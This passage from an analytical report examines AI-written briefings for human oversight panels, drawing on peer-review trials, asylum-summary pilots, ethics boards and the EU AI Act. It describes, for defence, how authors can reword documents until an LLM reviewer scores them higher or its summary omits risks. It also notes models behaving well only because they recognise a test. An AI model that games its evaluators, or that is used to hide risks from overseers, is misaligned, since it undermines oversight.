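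The best evidence on cause comes from comparing memos written at different times of year. Blake, Hacker and Hopwood argue in *Seasonal Affective Disorder* that new clerks, who arrive in the summer, are cautious at first and grow bolder once they have seen how the justices respond at a long conference in late September. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, their analysis of the 2008 to 2012 terms found that early memos were much less likely than later ones to recommend granting review. The effect was substantial even after they controlled for many other features of the petitions.

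Arriving in July doesn't make a petition weaker, so the timing works a little like a natural experiment. It's imperfect because the justices consider the summer's petitions together at the long conference and presumably have less time for each, which could lower a summer petition's chances whatever its memo recommended. Even so, I find this evidence more convincing than the rates of agreement. It suggests that a cautious clerk who writes a shared memo can make the Court more cautious too. A clerk learns from the September conference, but an LLM that systematically understates a certain kind of risk will keep doing so until somebody notices and changes it.

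The justices seem to adjust for who wrote the memo. In the 1986 to 1993 terms, among petitions serious enough for the justices to discuss, they were more likely to follow a recommendation to grant when it came from the clerk of an ideologically close colleague. They were also more likely to follow a recommendation that fitted the other information in the memo. Members of an oversight panel can check whether an AI briefing's recommendation fits the rest of the briefing, but they will find it much harder to adjust for who wrote it, because few of them know which way a given model leans.

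### AI in ethics review

Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*, proposed that ethics boards use LLMs built for ethics review. An institution would train such a model on the ethics review literature and its own past decisions, and let it look up current rules. The model could screen applications before the meeting, summarise protocols and flag departures from precedent. People would still make the final decision. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge the risk of over-reliance and call for pilot studies.

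A model of this kind could help with the gaps that Lidz's team recorded by checking every protocol for a comparison of risks and benefits and alerting the board when one was missing. It would also flag the awkward subjects that animal committees seem to avoid until someone else has mentioned them. But much of this benefit may not require an LLM. Lidz thought a checklist used by the chair might be enough.

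Using precedent is more doubtful. Half of the reviews in Lidz's sample contained no comparison of risks and benefits, so a model trained on those decisions would not flag another protocol without one as unusual. It might even flag the first board that insisted on a comparison. Because each institution would supply its own decisions, the model could make a board more consistent with its own past decisions while preserving the differences between boards.

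Past decisions are also poor training material because boards rarely learn whether they were right. If a board refuses a study, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. If it approves one and no one is harmed, the board may have judged well or been lucky. According to a summary published by HHS, the US health department, there is still no agreed way to judge how effective ethics boards are. Nicholls and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review*, found 198 papers on the subject, of which 74% examined administrative processes and only seven studied the people who take part in research. A model trained on a board's records would learn what that board used to do, including its mistakes, because the records would not show which decisions were wrong.

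Researchers have started to test whether LLMs read protocols accurately, but only on a small scale. One test put 32 queries to three models about six trial applications. Six applications can expose a model that fails often, but a model that makes a serious error on one application in twenty would make none on all six about 74% of the time. The queries also cover only what the examiner thought to ask, while a board needs to hear about problems nobody anticipated, such as the exclusion of a group of patients.

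Nobody seems to have published a study of how an AI summary changed an ethics board's actual deliberation. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. A board could randomly choose which protocols come with an AI summary and record its meetings. People who don't know which protocols had a summary could then count the criteria that members discuss, as Lidz's team did. If the summaries raised the share of reviews that compare risks with benefits from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 protocols in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A board of Murray State's size reviews fewer than that in a decade, so several boards would have to take part. Willing boards may be hard to find, since about half of those that Lidz's team approached refused to be recorded.

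## Field trials in peer review and government casework

Conferences and government departments already give AI-written assessments and summaries to people who make real decisions. The largest trials come from peer review, in which several researchers separately assess a paper before a senior colleague decides whether a conference should accept it. The evidence on casework comes from the British asylum system, where officials read an AI summary of an interview before they decide a claim. Neither setting involves a panel that oversees AI, but the readers have their own knowledge and their decisions have consequences, which was rarely true in laboratory studies.

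### Feedback on a finished review

The best-designed trial took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly assigned 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system privately sent reviewers optional suggestions on 18,946 of the assigned reviews, and most of the rest needed none.

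Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure excludes reviews that were already good enough, but reviewers revised at least 22% of all reviews assigned to feedback. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

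Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. They saw only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so this isn't the average effect. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which a review's length biased people's judgments of its quality.

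The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so any effect on the acceptance rate was probably small. But feedback could have changed which papers the conference accepted without changing the rate, and nobody knows which papers should have been accepted.

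The trial tested AI feedback on reviewers' assessments rather than briefings. Reviewers had read the paper and committed to an assessment before they saw any AI text, and the feedback contained no verdict. Both features should limit anchoring. An oversight panel could copy them by having members write notes on the file and then asking an LLM to point out vague or mistaken ones. The trial provides less evidence on whether an LLM can supply facts that members missed. The system rarely corrected misunderstandings, because it had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong, and its designers did not want it to add new ideas. The main results also do not show whether feedback made reviews of the same paper more alike.

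### An AI review beside the human ones

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further at its 2026 conference and gave every paper in full review an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. OpenAI donated the computing credits, and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, initiated the pilot. Each AI review was labeled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation. Senior committee members could read it alongside at least two human reviews when deciding which papers advanced to a second round.

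Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, with 2,009 of them about AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they had not considered. They also rated AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points).

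Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. People also complained about the length of the reviews and about the AI misreading equations and tables. A hospital committee might have the same problem with a briefing that lists twenty small discrepancies in a vendor's report and gives the missed bleeds no more space than the rest.

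Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in 783 versions of published papers. The finished AI reviews caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% (69 of 154) of those in significance, such as an overstated contribution. A separate step that checked only significance caught 82 of the 154, so the system found at least 13 errors that it then left out of the finished reviews. A panel that keeps the intermediate findings could recover such errors.

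Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said that it hadn't. That is weak evidence of how much it influenced them. The lawyers who called a dice roll irrelevant were mistaken about what had swayed them, and these respondents had chosen to answer a survey. A small share of readers can also affect a large share of papers. If four people read each AI review and each has an independent 13.8% chance of changing their mind, at least one will do so on

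$$1-0.862^4 \approx 45\%$$

of papers. The real share would be lower if the same striking reviews changed several minds at once.

Every paper received an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show whether decisions improved. Only 129 of the questionnaires about AI reviews came from the senior members who weighed all the reviews together, and theirs is the role most like that of a panel member with a briefing. NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, describes an experiment that should be more informative. It randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to assess each paper without help, with open-ended access to an LLM, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Senior colleagues then judge the reviews without knowing which kind of help the reviewer had.

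### How alike AI reviews are

Many reviewers already use AI on their own initiative. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated.

To measure similarity, Baumann and colleagues used an OpenAI model that turns each review into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. For two reviews with embeddings $r$ and $r'$, the similarity is

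$$\text{sim}(r,r') = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert r' \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Baumann and colleagues calculated this for the real reviews and for a simulation in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers. The last column below gives the difference in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Human reviews | AI reviews | Difference |
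|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews, different papers | 0.467 | 0.486 | 0.29 |
| Simulation, same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 | 1.47 |
| Simulation, different papers, Claude | 0.470 | 0.553 | 1.41 |
| Simulation, different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 | 3.55 |

The effect among real reviews is small. If similarity is roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen pair of AI reviews is more alike than a randomly chosen pair of other reviews 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the simulation, one paper's AI reviews would be more alike than another paper's human reviews about 85% of the time. The 58% figure may be somewhat too low because its comparison group includes reviews that people wrote with some AI help.

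The simulation used two models and one fixed prompt, so it probably exaggerates what happens when people choose their own tools. But an organisation that adopts a standard briefing tool also uses one prompt, and often one model, so the simulation may be the better guide for oversight panels. It is also the only part of the study that reports how similar reviews of the same paper were. The field comparison covers reviews of different papers, which are less relevant to whether panel members notice different things about one case.

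Part of the similarity comes from stock phrases. Claude's most common one, "how does the method handle", appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas no phrase in the real ICLR reviews reached 1%. A stock question does little harm and may even be a good one. Boilerplate in the opening summaries doesn't explain the result, because the differences grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, to 0.35 standard deviations in the field and 1.93 for the same paper in the simulation.

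Similar wording does not necessarily mean similar judgement, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. "The test set is large enough to support the conclusion" and "The test set is too small to support the conclusion" share most of their words but would lead a committee to opposite decisions. Two reviewers could also make the same criticism in quite different words. For panels, a better measure would be the number of distinct problems that members raise, as in the studies of ethics boards.

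The scores measure judgement more directly. In the simulation, different AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with people's scores. With only 60 papers, the second figure is very imprecise and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The gap suggests that the AI reviewers agreed on something other than what people were looking for, but it doesn't show who was right.

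### When convergence might be a gain

Human reviewers disagree so much that some convergence could be welcome. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in which roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment there in which two committees differed on about a quarter of all decisions. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and half of its choices match the other's, then each accepts an eighth of all papers that the other rejects, and they differ on a quarter in total. Committees that each picked a quarter of the papers by lottery would differ on 37.5%, which is not hugely worse.

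Consistency is also valuable in itself in some kinds of oversight. Two people with the same disability and the same evidence should get the same answer from a benefits tribunal, whichever panel hears them. If a briefing leads every panel to notice the same decisive document, the resulting agreement is what the law is meant to produce.

Baumann and colleagues reply that people's errors are spread across reviewers and partly cancel out, while AI errors are correlated. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on the size of the shared error. By the earlier formula for the average of several estimates, $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$, if AI help reduces reviewers' own errors from $\sigma = 2$ points to 1, a panel of four gains as long as the shared error $b$ is below about 0.87 points. A constant tendency to be generous wouldn't matter much here, because anyone who knows about it can subtract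 it. GPT, for example, gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 4.3 from people. Errors that affect particular cases are more damaging, such as when the LLM doesn't recognise a system's weakness.

Neither experiment measured $b$. The nearest evidence is a comparison of 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one human and one AI review. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This gap doesn't show that the AI reviews were less accurate, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have discounted those that looked AI-written. Papers also usually had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier.

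### Rewriting a paper to please an AI reviewer

An author who knows that an AI will read a paper can write for the AI. Baumann and colleagues used the same 60 papers to test how easy this is. They gave an LLM each paper's text and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite that would score higher. The LLM could not run new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, AI review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

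Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewrites contained more hedging words, such as "may", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". The edits that went beyond style were mostly invented interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewritten papers were also more alike, by about one standard deviation on the similarity measure.

Clearer writing is a merit, so part of the increase may have been deserved. The experiment compared only AI scores, so it can't show how human reviewers would have reacted to the same rewrites. The 0.45-point increase is modest, though it would matter for a paper close to the threshold. The procedure should worry an oversight panel more, because it requires no hidden instructions, technical skill or breach of the conference's rules.

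The vendor of a brain-scan system usually writes much of the file that a hospital committee reviews. It could ask an LLM to summarise a draft of its test report, see that the summary mentions missed bleeds, and reword the draft until the summary no longer does, without making any sentence in the report false. A vendor that only asks an LLM to make its report more convincing might get a similar result without intending to mislead anyone. Human readers can be persuaded too, but a vendor can't test draft after draft on the committee's own radiologist, as it can on an LLM for 25 cents a time. This risk is inferred from evidence about scores rather than summaries, and the size of the effect on briefings is unknown.

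Switching models would offer only limited protection, since increases outnumbered decreases for all three reviewing models. The increases tended to be larger when a GPT model reviewed another GPT model's rewrite than when Claude did, which fits other evidence that LLMs favour text from their own family. A company board would be especially exposed to this bias if the developer's own model both drafted and summarised the test report. A more promising safeguard is to base the briefing partly on material the reviewed party did not write, such as the hospital's incident reports and the system's raw logs.

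### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, decides asylum claims. An interview transcript can run to more than 50 pages, and in 2024 the ministry piloted an LLM that summarises it for the caseworker. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with a summary spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group.

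Caseworkers logged the times themselves, for 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. The Home Office chose two available offices and does not describe assigning caseworkers at random, so the faster group might have been faster anyway. Of the 26 people who answered a survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

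The evaluation measured decision quality, but not well. Assessors checked a sample of decisions from each group, found a similar share to be sound, and attributed none of the faults to the summaries. The published evaluation doesn't report that share or the sample size. Even if the assessors had checked every logged case, the difference between the groups would have had to be at least about 16 percentage points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The finding therefore rules out a very large decline in quality, but not a moderate one.

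Decision quality was already poor without AI. According to *A quick one from me on the stats*, the Home Office's own figure for decision quality in 2023/24 was 52%. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years, partly because managers concentrated on the number of decisions. Leaving quality unchanged is therefore not much of an achievement. Because quality is so low, a good summary could also improve it, for example by showing a new caseworker which parts of a long interview matter.

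A more serious limitation of the pilot is that specialists read every summary before any caseworker used it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation therefore shows how people decide with summaries that have already passed a human check. The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

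Illingworth reports the results of those checks from a Home Office disclosure. Of 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed. In a second review of 56 doubtful ones, 30 failed again, so a cautious estimate of the failure rate is 15%. Illingworth also estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in four months. If each had a summary, between 10,000 and 16,000 faulty summaries would have reached caseworkers.

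The higher failure rate doesn't prove that the tool got worse, because the two checks used different standards. Since the rollout, a summary fails if it is little help in getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Assessors also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score there can't make a summary fail. The true rate of serious omissions could therefore be higher than 22%.

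Ministers reply that the summary does not replace the interview record. Norris, then the responsible minister, said in a parliamentary reply (*Asylum*, 2026) that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is only an aid. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes are time spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This is plausible but not certain, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read all of it faster, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Nobody measured which pages they read, though the Home Office could do this as easily as the American hospital group tracked which files its ethics board members opened.

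None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the pilot felt that a summary had influenced their decision. Their answers deserve no more weight than those of the AAAI reviewers. The summaries also gave no page references, which made errors harder to trace, and some caseworkers complained that the summaries saved little time as a result. Claimants could often spot a missing fact at once, but the Home Office does not tell them about the summary or show it to them. They can, however, correct the interview record.

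The same document evaluates a second tool, which searches and summarises official information about conditions in claimants' home countries. Fifty caseworkers with the tool and 30 without it logged 484 cases, and those with it saved an average of 37 minutes per case. This tool does give references, and caseworkers have to open the full source before they rely on it. Users said that 82% of its answers provided enough information and references. The two tools do different jobs, so the larger saving is weak evidence about the effect of references, but the requirement to open the source didn't prevent a large saving. Assessors again found similar decision quality in a sample of unstated size.

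Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps in these evaluations. The British information regulator (ICO) ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold requested information about how it evaluated the pilots. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the borders inspectorate is considering an investigation and that the Home Office has promised updated evaluations.

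A much better evaluation would be feasible. The Home Office could randomly decide which cases come with a summary, leave the faulty summaries in, and have assessors judge the decisions without knowing which caseworkers had one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points in decision quality, it would need to check about 1,600 decisions in each group. On Illingworth's figures, that is less than a fifth of the cases it handles in a month.

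## Documents and case reports on panels that oversee AI

Lawmakers and researchers have written much more about what people who oversee AI should be able to do than about what those people should read. Their documents allow for AI-prepared briefings but contain few rules for them.

### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the law's term for a tendency to rely on AI output automatically or too much.

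Awareness of bias is probably a weak safeguard. Warnings about anchoring made no difference in the 2024 replication study. Awareness is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. A panel member who can explain automation bias could still miss information that the briefing left out.

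Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The value of a second person depends on what "separately" means. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 1% of them. Now suppose both read the same AI-written note about the match, and the note misleads both of them in 5% of cases. The share of false matches that get through rises to

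$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 6\%.$$

Article 14 doesn't specify whether two people who read the same note have verified a match separately.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a law published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, employment, migration and the courts. For AI in regulated products, which probably includes the brain-scan system, the date is 2 August 2028. The same law also relaxed a duty that already applied, so organisations must now support the development of their staff's understanding of the AI they use, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

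Two gaps matter for briefings. Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it doesn't cover a board that decides whether to release a model. The oversight duties also exclude AI that only performs "a preparatory task". Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law professor in Dresden, raised this exception and asked how to interpret it at a 2025 research seminar, recorded in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). Writing a briefing is preparatory, so an LLM that shapes every decision of an oversight panel might need no human oversight of its own.

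### What the guidance adds

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the source of the automated welfare system example, mostly lists assumptions that fail in practice. One is that overseers can use their formal powers. Poland's employment service let advisers override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded the number of notices more than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

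Overseers may also put their employer first, which a more complete briefing would not change. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to favour the company's interests.

Some of the EDPS's advice fits poorly with the experiments. The EDPS recommends that systems give a confidence score and a clear rationale, though it also warns that explanations can increase over-reliance. Jain and colleagues found that people followed wrong verdicts more when the verdicts came with an explanation or a confidence score. For a briefing, evidence-only assistance looks safer than following the EDPS's recommendation in full.

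The most useful proposal for briefings comes from Johann Laux of Oxford University, whose principles of "institutionalised distrust" the EDPS adopts. He proposes that organisations disclose whether their human oversight relies on AI and, if so, which data and methods it uses. A panel could meet this standard by publishing the name of the model that wrote its briefing, the model's instructions and a list of the documents it read.

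Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting oversight, which includes an entry for the failure modes of any technology that supports the overseers. An LLM that writes briefings should be listed in that entry, along with its omission rate. The template also separates oversight of single outputs from oversight of patterns over time. A committee could read a complete briefing on one patient's scan and still not know whether the AI's accuracy has dropped since a scanner upgrade.

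Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. These were exercises on paper, so they show that the template can reveal a badly designed process, but not that it reduces harm.

### What is public about real panels

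Public material on real panels rarely describes their briefings in detail. OpenAI and Duke disclose who or what informs their committees. An outsider would need to compare the briefing with the file to learn what the briefing left out.

Six companies have promised a more formal arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are the signatories of a White House accord of 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it has four layers:

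1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord is voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A committee could therefore hold its first meeting a month after the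 company hired an auditor, without a finished audit to read.

The committee will receive reports from three sources, which is better than one. However, the terms Mascellino describes don't specify how to prepare the reports or whether an AI may write them. If the company's own model condensed all three into one briefing, the committee would lose much of the benefit of separate sources.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is more public about its cases. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Although AI made the video, it did not necessarily make the decision to leave it up. The Board takes appeals and invites public comments, which lets it hear from people outside Meta. It is also preparing guidance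 on how platforms should use LLMs to moderate content, as its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced in October.

### How these panels differ from the groups studied

The author of the briefing may be the system under review, or a close relative with the same blind spots. This makes a reassuring briefing less informative. Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw, and no briefing ever reports a flaw that isn't there. An unrelated author reports real flaws 90% of the time, and a related one 40%. After a clean briefing, the chance that the model is flawed is

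$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

with the unrelated author, but 6.3% with the related one. A board that treats both briefings alike would underestimate the risk nearly sixfold. The student groups met nothing like this, since nobody had reason to think that their information sheets shared a weakness with the candidates.

Having a human write the briefing instead of an AI would not automatically make it independent, because human advisers can also be too close to the party under review. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

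Oversight panels also differ from the groups in hidden-profile experiments, which had the answer between them. On an oversight panel, the AI may understand something that no member does, and discussion among the members can't supply it. The World Economic Forum piece illustrates the gap with GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65% and the leading model scored about 94% by 2026. Overseers also lose skill as the AI takes over the work they used to practise on.

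The piece goes too far in concluding that oversight becomes a mere formality when overseers can no longer do the work unaided. A committee that reads scans less well than the AI can still ask whether the vendor's test included images from the new scanner, provided it has someone who knows that scanners matter. Being unable to do the work is a much more serious problem for a board that must judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, since even specialists find this difficult.

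The right answer is often unknown, too. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret evidence, but panels get this feedback more often for some decisions than for others. A board may find out that a model it released was dangerous, but it rarely learns whether it was right to hold one back, just as an ethics board rarely learns whether it was right to refuse a study. Board members could therefore use briefings for years without learning whether the briefings improved their decisions, whereas an experimenter can quickly count the correct choices.

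Finally, panels that oversee AI may have many cases to review, while most groups in the experiments considered one or a few. The EDPS suggests reviewing a sample when there are too many decisions to check, but notes that this review comes after any harm and doesn't protect people outside the sample. Sampling can also miss rare failures. If an AI makes a certain error in one case out of 500, a panel that reviews 100 random cases has an 82% chance of seeing none. It would need to review about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

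A tribunal with hundreds of similar cases can test different briefings against each other, as the Home Office could with asylum claims, but a board that decides on four models a year can't learn much this way.

Organisations could try several procedures to keep the benefits of a briefing while limiting the harm. The evidence for them comes mostly from other settings.

### Judging before reading the briefing

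Panel members who record their own judgement before they see the briefing can compare the two. Psychologists call this kind of step "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The EDPS recommends it for non-urgent decisions and reports that some radiology departments already encourage clinicians to judge an image before the AI's assessment appears. It illustrates the problem this is meant to prevent with a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Even experienced radiologists became significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

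Recchia's participants made an early judgement but were still not independent enough to outperform the AI. The larger danger is that panel members commit themselves on too little evidence, as Faulmüller's participants did after one partial list. Members should therefore privately write down a provisional probability and the facts behind it, and nobody should ask them to defend it.

Early judgements are also useful to whoever checks the panel. Outside auditors found that Spanish police followed Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly treats this as a reason for questions and not as proof of deference. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which officers would have agreed with the system anyway. If they never abandon a view that the system shares, the share of disagreements in which they give way is

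$$\frac{0.95-a}{1-a}.$$

This is 50% if they would have agreed in 90% of cases, and 88% if they would have agreed in 60%. It is possible to tell which figure is right only if they recorded their judgement beforehand.

A panel can use the same comparison to decide which cases to read closely. In the earlier example, the majority of five independent members is right 83.7% of the time and the briefing is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority and the briefing disagree in about 30% of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. The panel could therefore read the originals closely only when the majority and the briefing disagree. But members must know enough to be right 70% of the time without the briefing, which requires some of the reading that the briefing was supposed to save.

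Two older methods extend this idea to the discussion. In estimate-talk-estimate, members write private estimates, discuss them, and then write new ones. In the Delphi method, a coordinator circulates an anonymous summary of members' answers and reasons, and members revise their answers over several rounds without meeting. Both methods protect members from being swayed by the most outspoken member, but the Delphi coordinator's summary is itself a briefing and could anchor everyone.

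The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues followed the estimate-talk-estimate pattern, but the AI facilitator still seems to have shifted some allocations. The researchers could measure how far each group moved only because they had the first estimates. With either method, the first round should circulate facts and reasons without verdicts, because groups in an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt did better when they exchanged facts before preferences.

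### Giving members different originals

If panel members can't each read the whole file, they can divide it. Each member reads the full briefing and one part of the original evidence, then checks whether the briefing omits anything important from that part. Unlike the primary-reviewer system, this gives every member some of the original evidence to read.

The earlier estimate was 0.44 harmful gaps in a typical briefing if members can't fill any of them. Suppose that members divide the file among themselves, notice 70% of the facts in their parts that the briefing omits, and raise 80% of those they notice. They would then fill 56% of the gaps, and the expected number would fall to about 0.19. With a 300-page file and five members, each would spend two hours reading at two minutes a page.

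The division recreates the conditions of a hidden profile, because only one member now knows each omitted fact. A short written note before the meeting would help. If the safety officer writes "two incident reports describe late diagnoses" and gives the page numbers, every member knows the fact and can check it.

The assignments should name a person for each part of the file, because clear instructions helped at WellSpan and two people who share a duty may each leave it to the other. For the most important part, a panel could use what the EDPS calls a parallel "four-eyes" check, which doubles the reading by having two people assess the same material without knowing each other's conclusions.

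### Using unrelated sources

Two briefings protect a panel only if they omit different things. If each omits a given fact with probability 0.2, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their omissions, both omit it with probability

$$0.2^2 + \rho \times 0.2 \times 0.8.$$

This is 4% for unrelated omissions, 12% for a correlation of 0.5, and 20% if both always leave out the same facts.

Buying a second model may not lower the correlation much, since different models tended to omit the same information from research papers. A mix of models from different companies did better, however, in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. Using different evidence for each briefing should help more than using a different model. If one briefing came from the vendor's tests and another from the hospital's incident log, they could contain different facts even if the two models were identical.

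The board committees under the White House accord will be an early test of this approach. The reports' independence will depend on the auditors' access. An external auditor who sees only logs the control team selected can't report an incident the team left out. Laux also proposes term limits or rotation for people in supervisory roles, to keep them from growing too close to the organisation they check.

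Extra briefings take time to read, and members may skip them, as many of Jain's participants may have done with the opposed AI arguments. Software could reduce the reading by showing only the facts that appear in one briefing and not in the other, so that members wouldn't have to read the same accuracy figures twice.

### Linking claims to their sources

Linking each statement in a briefing to its source page makes errors much easier to find. The links cost almost nothing once the software works, and Duke's platform and the Home Office's country-information tool already provide references.

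Links help only if people follow them. The World Economic Forum piece cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the automation's mistake was available. An explanation that is easy to understand may even discourage people from checking. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong AI recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

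A panel can get far more from the same effort if it divides the checks. Suppose a briefing makes 40 claims and misreports two of them. If all five members check the same five claims, chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the errors is

$$1 - \frac{35}{40} \times \frac{34}{39} \approx 24\%.$$

If each member checks a different five claims, they cover 25, and the chance of catching an error rises to 87%. Members who chose their own claims would probably all check the first page. The calculation assumes that a checker recognises the error, but many participants in *Bias in the Loop* did not when doing so required expert knowledge. Specialists should therefore check the claims in their own field, and every member should also check a random share.

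Even perfect links would not have led the committee to the audit annex, since a missing fact has no claim to link from.

### Asking what the briefing lacks

Before the discussion, a chair can ask each member to write down what the briefing doesn't mention. This brings in members' own knowledge, which an LLM can't find in the file, and makes it normal to add to the briefing. In the sampling model, on average about 0.9 of the three facts that committee members know from their own work would come up without prompting. If a direct question doubled each member's chance of mentioning theirs, the average would rise to 1.8. None of the studies described here measured how such a question affects an oversight panel's use of a briefing.

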